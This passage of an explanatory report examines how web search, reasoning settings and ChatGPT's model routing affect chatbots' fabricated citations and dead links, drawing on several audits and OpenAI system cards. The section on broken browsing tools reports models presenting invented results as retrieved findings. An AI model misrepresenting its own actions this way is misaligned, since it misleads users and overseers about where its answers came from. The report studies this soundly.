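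| Subject | Opus 4.5, search off | Opus 4.5, search on | GPT-5.2, search off | GPT-5.2, search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average of all four | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Average without programming | 71.5% | 30.6% | 60.9% | 45.7% |

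The published averages include programming, where Opus did slightly worse with search. In the three subjects with citations, Opus's error rate fell by more than half with search, from 71.5% to 30.6%, and GPT-5.2's fell by a quarter.

Search didn't improve GPT-5.2's legal answers, and the small rise in its error rate may be due to chance. The researchers also ran another model, GLM-4.7, at three temperature settings, which control how often a model picks a less likely token. GLM-4.7's legal error rate varied between 64.6% and 69.4% with no clear trend. Search may also have less to correct in legal answers because many of the questions resemble bar exam questions about established rules, which a model can probably recall from many textbooks and court opinions.

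Only the opening questions were the same with and without search, because the follow-up questions depended on the model's earlier answers. This difference is very unlikely to explain drops of more than 50 points, such as those for Opus on research and medical guidelines.

### Real references that don't support the claim

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often each check failed. Subtracting the claims with a wrong reference from all failed claims leaves those that cite a real source correctly but aren't supported by it.

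| Research questions, share of claims | Opus 4.5, search off | Opus 4.5, search on | GPT-5.2, search off | GPT-5.2, search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated or corrupted reference | 38.6% | 7.0% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| Correct reference that doesn't support the claim | 45.4% | 22.6% | 47.2% | 46.2% |
| Correct reference that supports the claim | 16.0% | 70.4% | 24.7% | 47.4% |

Search removed about four-fifths of the wrong references for both models, but the share of unsupported citations only halved for Opus and hardly changed for GPT-5.2. Almost all of GPT-5.2's improvement on research questions therefore came from having fewer wrong references. With search on, 94% of GPT-5.2's references were correct, but nearly half of the claims attached to those references were still unsupported. Anyone who checks only that the papers exist will think the answer is much better than it is.

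Without search, a model may have learned little about a paper beyond its title. Fan and colleagues point out that titles recur all over the web, but the details of a study often appear only in its full text, so the training data contain them far less often. A search should supply the missing details if the model reads the paper. However, many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open directly from their search results. The models may often have seen only an abstract and filled in the rest.

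The researchers also noticed that Claude cited many more encyclopedic sources than GPT, which more often cited research papers. They think this probably explains why the two models differ so much on content. An encyclopedia article states its facts in plain text on an ordinary web page, so a model can repeat them fairly easily. If so, part of Opus's lead comes from citing easier sources, and someone who needs the original studies might not benefit from it.

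### Later turns and longer reasoning

Error rates rose from turn to turn in all three subjects with citations. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes, because a model's input for each answer includes the whole conversation so far. In research conversations without search, GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off later repeated 34 of the 166 wrong references it gave in the first turn (20%), while Opus repeated only 10 of 256 (4%).

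Repetition on that scale can't account for much of an increase in Opus's errors, although a mistake can mislead a model without reappearing as the same reference. The follow-up questions may also be harder, because the instructions for writing them call for specific questions that build on the earlier answers. In programming, the error rate fell with each turn, and the researchers do attribute that drop to the questions. A conversation that began with building a program often narrowed to repairing one function.

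Reasoning mode helped less than search. It lowered GPT-5.2's average error rate from 58.8% to 53.8%, about a third of the further drop that search produced. Most of the gain came from law, where the rate fell from 46.4% to 33.5%. The rate fell by 4 points on research questions and rose by about 1 point on medical guidelines. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one.

Longer reasoning didn't reliably help either. GPT-5.2's legal error rate was 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high, while Opus stayed at around 45% throughout. With more effort, both models made more claims and cited more sources. Opus cited 734 different legal sources at low effort and 1,073 at high. Fan and colleagues see this as an added risk. A longer answer may draw on sources that the model has learned less well, though making more claims doesn't in itself raise the error rate.

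This pattern makes sense if the main problem is missing information. Reasoning can help a model apply a legal rule it has learned or detect its own uncertainty, but it can't supply a paper's results if they aren't stored in the model's weights.

The researchers also asked 350 short questions, some about obscure real works and some about works they had made up. One asked for the DOI of a paper with six citations, and another asked who wrote "Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic Metamaterials", which doesn't exist. The models tended to abstain when the work was invented, but they often gave wrong answers about the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure paper leaves some traces in the weights, enough to prompt a guess but not a correct answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku made what looks like a similar error when it falsely attributed a paper to Andrej Karpathy, a name it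 recognised. Search can help most with obscure real papers, because there is a real record to find.

### GPT-5 with browsing on and off

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports tests with browsing on and off, though they check facts rather than references. OpenAI trained GPT-5 for both because ChatGPT can browse the web by default, while many requests from developers' software don't use browsing.

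The test questions came from two public benchmarks. Those from LongFact require detailed answers about people, places and broad concepts, and those from FActScore require biographies of notable people. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3 listed the factual claims in each answer. Another instance of o3 then looked them up online in batches of ten and marked each one true, false or unsure.

The reasoning version of GPT-5, gpt-5-thinking, made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, both with browsing and without it. The similarly large advantage without browsing suggests that GPT-5 didn't improve on o3 only by searching better. These results compare two models under the same conditions, so they don't measure how much search helps either one.

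Search also has very few errors to correct on LongFact. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models can reach an error rate of around 1% on it without browsing. Its questions are about well-documented subjects, on which the training data contain a lot of text.

The effect is much larger on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking answered 55% correctly and 40% incorrectly without the web. With web search it can reach 95.1%, according to Fan and colleagues. They say about 3% of the benchmark's answers are probably wrong, so a model can hardly do better. The two scores come from separate reports and perhaps different settings, but that is unlikely to explain much of a 40-point gap.

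The benefit of search depends on what the model has learned and what the web page contains. On LongFact, the model already knows most of the answers. On SimpleQA, it often doesn't, but a web page may state the answer in a single line. On HalluHard's research questions, the model has to find the right paper and then report details that may be deep inside it. The split between wrong and unsupported references shows that search helps a great deal with finding the paper but much less with reporting its contents.

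These results also explain why a company can truthfully report very low error rates with search while users still find unsupported citations. An answer about a famous person may contain fifty claims that any encyclopedia confirms. A literature review on a narrow topic contains few claims of that kind, and it needs a particular source for each claim it makes.

### When the browsing tool is broken

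A chatbot's search can also fail without the user noticing. OpenAI tested how models respond to tool failures by giving them tasks that required a tool such as a web browser, then disabling the tool or making it return error codes. Earlier models had sometimes made up the information they were supposed to retrieve.

OpenAI counted an answer as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions, for example by presenting an invented result as something the model had found. When the browsing tools were broken, 61% of o3's answers were deceptive, compared with 11% of gpt-5-thinking's.

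This is some of the best evidence that training can change what a model does when it finds no source. OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks it could not complete, including some with broken tools, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. The drop in deceptive answers is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' argument that the usual grading encourages guessing.

But the test closely resembles the training, so the improvement may not extend to every failed search. The same system card includes a broader test, AbstentionBench, in which a model should decline questions that are unanswerable or badly posed. Gpt-5-thinking recognised 53% of those questions and o3 recognised 44%. This is a much smaller improvement than on the first test.

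An error code is also easy to recognise. When someone asks for a paper to support a doubtful claim, the search usually works but returns pages about something slightly different, and the model has to reject them all as inadequate. OpenAI's test doesn't cover this situation, which is probably more common in citation requests than a broken browser.

In 11% of answers, a model with a broken search tool still misled the user about what it had done. Users who see that search is on have good reason to assume that the references came from the web, so they may find an invented reference more convincing than they would from a chatbot without search.

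### Searching a library of papers

Akari Asai and colleagues built OpenScholar, a search system for scientific questions, and described it in *Nature* in 2026. It searches a collection of 45 million open-access papers instead of the whole web. A language model writes an answer from the retrieved passages, then criticises and revises its draft, searching again if necessary.

Researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o both alone and inside OpenScholar, a system that searches scientific papers. Alone, GPT-4o invented between 78% and 90% of its citations. Inside OpenScholar, its answers were 12% better for correctness. Experts preferred these answers to ones written by other experts 70% of the time, compared with 32% for the answers GPT-4o gave alone.

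OpenScholar takes its citations from papers in its own collection, which leaves little opportunity to invent one. This is a stronger safeguard than a general chatbot has, because a chatbot can still cite from memory. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search, since the self-criticism may account for part of the gain in correctness. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and newer models have better recall.

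### A comparison in which search made little difference

Xu and colleagues got a very different result when they audited 13 models. They ran each request with and without web search and step-by-step prompting. With both switched on, the average share of references that matched no known title rose slightly, from 52.65% to 54.78%.

| Model | Invented references, both settings off | Both settings on |
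|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS 1.5 | 75.78% | 94.50% |
| GPT-5 | 42.54% | 58.97% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.22% | 47.50% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 75.77% | 68.12% |
| Average of the other nine | 49.57% | 49.22% |

UI-TARS and GPT-5 account for the whole increase, and without them the average falls by 0.7 points. The figure for UI-TARS is also weak evidence, because about half of its replies in the audit were unreadable and don't count towards the rates. Its overall rate of 78.64% is so close to its rate with the settings off that only about 15% of its usable references can have come from the runs with the settings on.

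Turning on search changed the hallucination rate by less than one percentage point for nine of the 13 models. These changes are well within the margin of error, which is surprising if the models were really searching. A model that invents 80% of its references from memory but only 10% when it searches would have an overall rate of 73% if it searched for just one request in ten. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and dropped by only 0.6 points, so either it almost never searched or its searches barely helped.

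The first explanation is more likely. Xu and colleagues switched search on through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. They caution that this may not activate each company's full search tools, and they don't show that any searches took place. Their prompt also asked for references "based on your knowledge", which gave the models little reason to search, but in Rao and Callison-Burch's test the models searched for almost every entry.

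GPT-5 needs a separate explanation because its rate rose by 16 points and almost all its replies were readable. The settings evidently had an effect, but Xu and colleagues changed search and step-by-step prompting together, so their data can't show which was responsible. They don't explain the rise.

Search may have led GPT-5 to very recent papers that the checking software then failed to find. The hand check of 400 rejected references was unlikely to reveal this, since probably only about 20 of them came from GPT-5's runs with search. However, the software searches the open web for any title it can't find in the databases, so it should have found most of these recent papers. Alternatively, step-by-step prompting may have made GPT-5 choose less familiar papers. The models that Fan and colleagues tested did cite a wider range of sources when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.2's error rate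 didn't rise. Testing GPT-5 with only search or only step-by-step prompting would help to decide between these explanations.

### Which result to trust

Different scoring rules can't explain why the two studies' results conflict. Xu and colleagues checked only titles. Fan and colleagues counted a reference as wrong if any detail was wrong, yet they found the larger benefit from search. In their study, the share of Opus's references that were wrong fell from 38.6% to 7.0% with search.

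The tasks probably matter more. Fan and colleagues asked questions and let the models cite whatever supported their answers, so a model could base its answer on the pages it found. Xu and colleagues required a fixed number of papers, so a model whose search found too few suitable papers still had to produce the rest, perhaps from memory.

Fan and colleagues also used OpenAI's and Anthropic's own search tools with their default settings and changed nothing else, so their result is the better guide to what a working search does. However, they tested only two models with search. They left out Gemini because their judge couldn't open the links its search returned, and the open models had no built-in search to test.

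The result from Xu and colleagues is still a useful warning that users may not be able to tell from a setting labelled "search" where a model's references come from. The setting left the rate of invented references unchanged in nine of 13 models. Many people use models through outside services or other companies' software. To know where the references came from, they would have to see the searches themselves, or at least links to pages that the model opened.

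It is also unclear how far the figures apply to the latest models. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 came out in late 2025, and both companies have since replaced them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for a 2026 model, reports a 4.2% rate on an internal hallucination benchmark, compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't give separate rates with and without search. The benchmark probably doesn't test references, since the two rates differ by about a factor of three and OpenAI writes elsewhere in the post that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities.

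The post does show that current models are good at searching the web. Astra scored 91.5% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, and Sol and Claude Opus 5 also scored above 90%. They should therefore cite the wrong paper less often than 2025 models did. They may not improve as much on unsupported citations, since GPT-5.2 usually found a real paper and cited it correctly, then attached claims that the paper didn't support.

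## Routing between model variants and its effect on citations

The experimenters in these comparisons chose the model and its settings. An ordinary ChatGPT user may not have that choice, because a router can select the variant that answers each message. OpenAI made routing the default when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, and has since dropped most of it for individual users. If some variants invent more references than others, the risk of a made-up citation depends partly on a choice the user didn't make and may not see.

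### How the GPT-5 router worked

GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a group of models. According to OpenAI, a fast model called gpt-5-main answered most questions, and a slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, answered the harder ones. A router chose between them in real time based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools a request needed and any explicit intent, such as the words "think hard about this" in a prompt. When users reached their usage limits, a "mini" version of each model answered their remaining messages.

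OpenAI kept training the router on data from real use, including when users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred and how often answers were correct. The company can learn little about citations from the first two, because a user who doesn't notice that a reference is invented has no reason to switch models or prefer a different answer. A measure of correctness could detect invented references, but OpenAI doesn't say whether its measure covered references.

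Routing can save the extra time and computing power that reasoning would waste on a question like how many grams there are in an ounce. It can also give reasoning to people who would never look for the setting. Before GPT-5, users had to pick from a list of models that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a "very confusing mess" (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*).

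The people Goldman interviewed gave further reasons. Robert Nishihara, co-founder of the software company Anyscale, said a company can upgrade one model in a routed system without retraining the rest. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suggested that companies could keep using older models for questions whose answers don't change. This could cause problems with citations, because an older model would be a poor choice for a request about recent literature.

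### Complaints, and a gradual retreat

Users objected within days. Many had assumed GPT-5 was a single model, and Goldman reports that some suspected OpenAI of deceiving them. She also cites You, who told her he believed, but couldn't confirm, that the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, whose answers then contradicted each other. OpenAI said it had fixed faults in the routing. On 12 August 2025, five days after the launch, it let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

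That December, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. They now got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected reasoning from a menu. OpenAI wrote that the change would "maximize choice", while Gizmodo presented it as a way to cut costs. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), an unsigned news summary, attributes the change to a drop in daily users. It reports that the router had raised the use of reasoning models among free users from under 1% to 7% in four months, and that people apparently preferred quick answers to better ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that OpenAI should have taught users that slower answers are often better.

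When free users had to choose reasoning themselves, under 1% did. The Decoder, writing about OpenAI's later controls, also noted that users had largely ignored the model switcher. Without a router, free users get a more predictable service, but nearly all their requests for references probably go to a model that answers without much reasoning.

Paying users kept automatic switching for longer. In March 2026, OpenAI moved it into a settings menu, where it was on by default, according to TechRadar. In August, OpenAI came close to offering the single model it had promised at GPT-5's launch. It announced in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) that one model would produce both instant and reasoned answers for Plus and Pro subscribers, who could set the amount of reasoning with a slider. On 14 September, the company retired automatic switching to reasoning for those plans.

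The table shows the position in late October 2026, based on the release notes and on OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

| Plan | How the user sets reasoning | Automatic switching | At a usage limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | A "Think" button | None for reasoning | Everyday text chats have no fixed limit |
| Plus | A slider from Instant to High | For safety only | ChatGPT may continue with another model |
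| Pro | The same slider, plus Extra High and Pro | For safety only | The same; on the $200 plan, GPT-6 Pro gives way to GPT-5.6 at Medium |
| Business | The same levels as on the Pro plan | An optional setting adds reasoning to Instant | ChatGPT may continue with another model |

Paying users get GPT-6 Sol at every level except Pro, which runs the larger GPT-6 Astra. Free users get a smaller model, Luna. OpenAI's pages are inconsistent about whether Luna is the GPT-5.6 or the GPT-6 version.

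Other parts of ChatGPT still select models automatically. In November, Sood's *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter* (2026) reported that the company's "dots", agents that keep working between conversations, pick a model for each task and can combine several. Usage limits can also change the model, and may soon do so more often. According to ifanr's *ChatGPT即将到来的大更新，为何让老用户集体破防* (2026), from December advanced reasoning shares one allowance with the Work agent and the programming tool Codex on the Plus, Pro and Business plans. A subscriber could therefore use up the allowance on programming and have no advanced reasoning left when asking for references.

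Even when the user selects a model variant, ChatGPT decides for each message whether to search the web. OpenAI said it had improved that decision in GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026. Claude and Gemini can also answer without searching. TechRadar likened ChatGPT's March 2026 variant picker to Gemini's, but the public record of automatic routing is mostly about ChatGPT, and ChatGPT's routing history may not apply to Claude or Gemini.

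### What the variants can recall

Routing matters only if the variants differ. OpenAI tested GPT-5's variants on SimpleQA without web access and published the shares of correct and wrong answers. The last two columns are calculated from those figures.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 51% |
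| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano (for developers) | 11% | 31% | 58% | 74% |
| o4-mini (an earlier small model) | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |

Gpt-5-thinking-mini gave fewer than half as many correct answers as gpt-5-main and slightly more than half as many wrong ones, because it declined to answer about half of the questions. When it did answer, it was wrong slightly more often than gpt-5-main and clearly more often than gpt-5-thinking. Users therefore have less reason to trust an answer from the mini model, even though the model makes fewer errors in total.

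As in Kalai and colleagues' comparison, the older o4-mini gave far more wrong answers because it hardly ever declined. When a small model takes over at a usage limit, its tendency to abstain can therefore matter more than a slight difference in knowledge. But abstaining doesn't make the newer mini model a better choice than gpt-5-thinking. If a correct answer earns one point, the mini model scores higher only when each error loses more than about 2.4 points. At that penalty both models score far below zero, so a user would do better to ask neither.

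These results apply only loosely to references, since the mini model may abstain less when someone asks for a source. The table also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking were separate models. OpenAI gave no SimpleQA result for gpt-5-main-mini, which replaced gpt-5-main for users who reached the limit on ordinary messages.

The differences between the models for free and paying users may have been smaller a year later. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on financial, medical and legal prompts that required factual detail. Sol, the model for paying users, gave responses with at least one factual error 68% less often than GPT-5.5 Instant did, and Luna, the model for free users, gave them 62% less often. By those figures, Luna gave such responses about a fifth more often than Sol. OpenAI didn't report how often the errors involved references.

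### An audit with reasoning on and off

The most direct evidence about references comes from a small audit for ISPOR Europe 2026, a health-economics conference in Vienna. In *CONFIGURATION OVER CONTENT*, Campbell, Kallmes and Cichewicz asked one widely used chatbot, which they don't name, for a "comprehensive narrative review" of how common type 2 diabetes is. They asked separately about a whole country, South Asian women, and a single age band of those women.

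They put each question to the paid version with reasoning on and off and with web search on and off, and then to the free version. They did not specify how many references to give, and they checked all 152 references against the indexed literature.

| Setup | References | Fabricated | Rate | 95% interval, if references were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid, reasoning on | 71 | 1 | 1.4% | 0.2% to 8% |
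| Paid, reasoning off | 54 | 21 | 38.9% | 27% to 52% |
| Free | 27 | 5 | 18.5% | 8% to 37% |

The difference between reasoning on and off is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Reasoning mode also listed more papers, so its low rate did not come from listing fewer. If the researchers ran each combination once, it gave about 12 references per review, compared with 9 without reasoning.

However, the references weren't independent. On the same assumption, the 152 references came from only 15 texts, and the 21 fabricated ones came from at most six of those texts. One very bad review could account for a good part of the fabricated references. The true intervals are therefore wider than those in the table, and the free version's rate can't be reliably distinguished from that of the paid version used without reasoning.

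Campbell and colleagues don't say which model the free version used or whether it switched between modes. A router could explain the free version's result, since a mixture with about 54% of its references from reasoning mode would have the same rate. But the free version may instead have used a different model that invents fewer references than the paid one does without reasoning.

Search didn't reduce fabrication when reasoning was off, possibly because the chatbot had the search tool but didn't use it, as probably happened in Xu and colleagues' audit. With reasoning on, the chatbot fabricated only one reference across both search settings, so search had almost nothing left to improve. These results don't show that search is useless for references, or that a reasoning model doesn't need it.

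The near-perfect result with reasoning on also needs some caution. The researchers sorted references into accurate, "degraded" and fabricated, but gave rates only for the fabricated ones, so the other 70 may include references with wrong details. All three questions were about one well-studied disease, and a model can probably recall many real papers about it. In Fan and colleagues' broader and stricter tests, reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's average error rate only slightly.

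The narrow topic also weakens the claim in the study's title that settings matter more than content. Fabrication didn't increase as the questions became more specific, but all three were about diabetes, so the study didn't test whether an obscure subject would make a difference. Xu and colleagues found very large differences between fields of computer science.

All three researchers work for Nested Knowledge, which sells software for reviewing medical evidence. They conclude that reliable reviews need "fit-for-purpose tools" built around retrieval from sources, the kind of product their employer sells. The counts may still be right, but this commercial interest is a reason to want somebody else to replicate them with a named model.

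### What a mixture of variants would produce

The audit's rates can illustrate what a router might do to the average. Suppose that it sends a share $r$ of requests to reasoning mode and the rest to a fast mode, and that both modes give the same number of references per answer. The fabricated share is then

$$F = r\,p_{\text{reasoning}} + (1-r)\,p_{\text{fast}}$$

where $p_{\text{reasoning}}$ is 1 in 71 and $p_{\text{fast}}$ is 21 in 54.

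| Requests sent to reasoning | References fabricated | Fabricated references that come from the fast mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.9% | 100% |
| 7% | 36.3% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 20.1% | 97% |
| 90% | 5.2% | 75% |
| 100% | 1.4% | 0% |

If requests were split evenly between the variants, about 20% of the references would be fabricated. If 90% went to the reasoning variant, the rate would fall to about 5%, but three-quarters of the fabricated references would come from the other 10% of requests. The 5% average could therefore mislead users, because some would get answers in which almost two in five references don't exist.

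The 7% row uses the peak level of reasoning use among free users under the GPT-5 router, treated here as a share of requests. At that level, the router would have lowered the rate by only two or three percentage points compared with no reasoning. If the audit's rates applied to ChatGPT, the rollback in December 2025 would have made little difference to the average free user's references, but more to those of the few users whose requests the router had been sending to the reasoning model.

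The assumption of equal reference counts has little effect. If reasoning mode gives 12 references for every 9 from the fast mode, as the audit suggests, the rates for the even split and the 90% split fall to about 18% and 4%. The uncertainty in the audit matters much more. The rate for the even split is 14% if both modes' rates are at the low ends of their intervals, and 30% if both are at the high ends.

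The formula also assumes that the router ignores what users ask for, which would defeat its purpose. Suppose that 10 of 100 messages ask for references. If the router sent those 10 to the fast mode, perhaps because they are short, and the other 90 to reasoning, about 39% of the references would be fabricated. If it sent only those 10 to reasoning, the rate would be 1.4%. The fabrication rate therefore depends on where the router sends requests for references, and the overall share of messages that get reasoning is a poor guide to it.

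### When another variant answers the follow-up

A follow-up request for sources may be especially easy to misroute. Suppose a user asks the 2025 version of ChatGPT how much houseplants improve the air in an office with a given size and ventilation rate. The question involves several quantities, so the router might well send it to gpt-5-thinking. The user then asks, "What is your source for that?" This message is short and contains no calculation or instruction to think hard, so the router could classify it as simple and send it to gpt-5-main.

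The fast model would then have to find a source for a claim it didn't write. The earlier answer would be in its context, but the reasoning behind it probably wouldn't, since some systems drop reasoning between turns. The two models also had different weights, so gpt-5-main might never have learned a paper that gpt-5-thinking could have named.

The gap may be larger when a user reaches a usage limit and the mini model takes over from gpt-5-thinking. On SimpleQA, the mini model failed to correctly answer at least 60% of the questions that the larger model got right. People who use a chatbot for research are more likely to reach a limit, possibly in the middle of a conversation.

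Routing could also help with the same follow-up. The router's choice of model depended partly on whether a request needed tools, and a request for a source is a good reason to search. The router could have sent the question to gpt-5-thinking, which might have looked for evidence and found that the first answer was wrong. The choice also depended on the type of conversation, so a technical discussion might have stayed with the reasoning model even if the next message was short. OpenAI hasn't published how the router handled such messages.

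No published study seems to have tested how routing itself affects citations. OpenAI tested each variant separately, and Campbell and colleagues set reasoning by hand in the paid version. You's laboratory has studied routing, but Goldman reports no results on references from that work. The idea that routed follow-ups produce more invented sources is therefore an inference from how the router worked and how the variants differ.

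Researchers could test part of routing's effect on citations without OpenAI's help. When the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it also planned to offer developers the fast and reasoning variants separately. With that access, researchers could take conversations begun with the reasoning variant, ask for a source, and compare the two variants' answers to see whether switching to the fast one makes the references worse. Only OpenAI has the records to show how often its router made that switch.

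The problem should have been smaller for Plus and Pro users since August 2026, because one model now produces both the quick and the reasoned answers. Even if a follow-up gets less reasoning than the original question, the model has the same weights and can recall the same papers. A difference like the one in the ISPOR audit could remain, since that audit may have compared two settings of a single model. Reaching a usage limit can also still switch a user to a different model.

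### Finding out which variant answered

Knowing which variant wrote a reference would help a user judge it, but ChatGPT has often made this hard to find out. The small models that took over at usage limits in 2026 didn't appear in the model menu. In the Business plan, ChatGPT can add reasoning while the menu still shows "Instant", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*, though the added reasoning probably makes the references better.

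How much a model reasons can change even if its name stays the same. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company shortened GPT-5.2's standard thinking time in January 2026 because users preferred faster answers. It also shortened the "Extended" setting by mistake, so people who had chosen longer reasoning got less of it than before for more than three weeks, until the company restored the setting on 4 February.

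Choosing a model manually doesn't always prevent routing either. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would send conversations with signs of acute distress to GPT-5 Instant, even if the user had chosen another non-reasoning model. It said ChatGPT would continue to name the active model when asked, but this helps only users who think to ask, ideally before a later message goes to a different model.

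The same lack of information affects research. Campbell and colleagues recommend that people who publish text written with a chatbot disclose its settings, but with automatic routing, an author may not know them. An audit that reports only "ChatGPT" and a date can combine results from several variants, and nobody can repeat it later with the same mixture.

In late 2026, individual users can at least ask for more reasoning before they request a source. Plus and Pro subscribers can move the slider up, and free users can press "Think". Neither setting guarantees a search, so it is safer to ask for one explicitly and open the pages the chatbot cites.

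## Audits of links and bibliographic details from chatbots that search

Opening the cited pages is worthwhile because a chatbot that searches can still give a link that doesn't work, or find the right paper but get its details wrong. In two audits from the University of Pennsylvania, Rao and colleagues tested whether the links that AI systems cite had ever worked, and Rao and Callison-Burch checked the bibliographic entries that three models wrote for known papers.

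### Dead links from ten systems

Rao and colleagues used answers to 100 research tasks, in Chinese and English, that other researchers had collected for a 2025 benchmark. They analysed ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Eight were models with ordinary web search, and two were deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report.

Their software requested every address in the answers. It counted a link as dead if the site didn't respond or returned any error except 403, which usually means the site is blocking automated visitors. It classed a dead link as stale if the Wayback Machine had a copy from any date, and as hallucinated if not.

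| System | Links per task | Dead | Stale | No archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 41 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 | 5.4% | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 5.4% | 0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3 | 7.4% | 0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4 | 8.7% | 0% | 8.7% |
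| GPT-4o | 4 | 8.8% | 0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 113 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |

By this test, between 3% and 13% of the links showed no sign of ever having existed. The paper gives a total of 53,090 links, but the links from the ten systems add up to only 23,269. The larger number probably includes systems that the researchers left out of the analysis. All ten systems date from 2024 or 2025, so the differences between them are more useful today than the rates themselves.

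Together, the two deep research agents did worse than the eight ordinary systems (10.7% against 4.8%). But Gemini's agent supplied 73% of the agents' links, so the combined rate mostly reflects its results. Gemini's agent invented links nearly three times as often as the same model with ordinary search. OpenAI's agent did better than all four of OpenAI's ordinary search models. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, though they couldn't check this.

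The number of bad links in a report also depends on how many links it has in total. At these rates, the average report from Gemini's agent contained about 15 links to pages that apparently never existed, while the average report from OpenAI's agent contained one or two.

The researchers also tested 168,021 links from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which answered experts' questions in 32 fields. About 8.2% of these links were dead, from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. The researchers took the links from the search tools' records of pages found, not from the text of the answers, so the models can't have made them up. The 8.2% is therefore the share of dead links in the search results, and the range of 3% to 13% comes only from the ten systems in the table.

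### Why four models had no stale links

GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and their mini versions gave about 110 dead links in total, and the archive had no copies of them. It had copies of more than 60% of the dead links from the two Claude models and OpenAI's agent.

Rao and colleagues argue that stale links are a sign of real searching. A search engine's index always includes some pages that have since disappeared, so a system that copies addresses from search results will sometimes cite one. If all of a system's dead links point to pages that never existed, it is probably making up those addresses itself.

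That is plausible, but a model writing from memory should also produce some stale links, because its training text contains many addresses that no longer work. Zero out of 110 is surprisingly low under either explanation. A technical fault may have contributed, since all four models come from one company. Some search tools add a tracking code to the addresses they return, and the archive may hold a page but not under that exact address. The software extracted links by looking for text that begins with "http", so it could also have picked up a stray bracket or Chinese full stop and turned a working link into a dead one.

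### Why the rates aren't lower bounds

Gaps in the archive make the rates reported by Rao and colleagues too high, because a page that has gone offline and has no archived copy counts as invented. Rao and colleagues nevertheless call their rates conservative lower bounds.

Their main argument is that they left unclear cases out. They opened 600 links with unclear results in a real browser and found that 89% were live or blocked, so leaving out blocked pages was reasonable. But the same check shows that the main test overcounted dead links in another way. It treated a failed connection as a dead link, and 34 of the 65 failed connections in the browser sample led to sites that were still running. The test also missed some dead links, because many sites redirect wrong addresses to a working home page, so an invented link to such a site would pass.

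Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) give a better idea of the size of the problem in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, which analyses real chats donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They ran a similar test, but counted a link as dead only if the site reported that the page was missing. The test labelled 2.0% of the links that ChatGPT had taken from its search results as hallucinated because the pages were missing and had no archived copy, but ChatGPT can't have invented addresses that its search engine supplied.

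ChatGPT also cited some links that weren't in its search results and presumably came from memory. Only 0.97% of these failed the test, perhaps because many pointed to Wikipedia, where an article's address is based on its title.

The links from search results also show roughly how many vanished pages the archive holds. Of the 5,756 that had gone missing, it had copies of 2,566, or 45%. Ainsworth, AlSum and colleagues (2012), in *How Much of the Web Is Archived?*, found that public archives held 35% to 90% of web addresses, depending on where the sample came from. If the archive holds a share $c$ of vanished pages, the corrected rate of invented links is

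$$\text{invented}=\text{dead}-\frac{\text{stale}}{c}$$

| System | Published rate | If the archive holds 90% of vanished pages | If it holds 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.2% | 2.7% | none |
| OpenAI deep research | 3.5% | 2.8% | none |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 13.3% | 12.7% | 6.9% |

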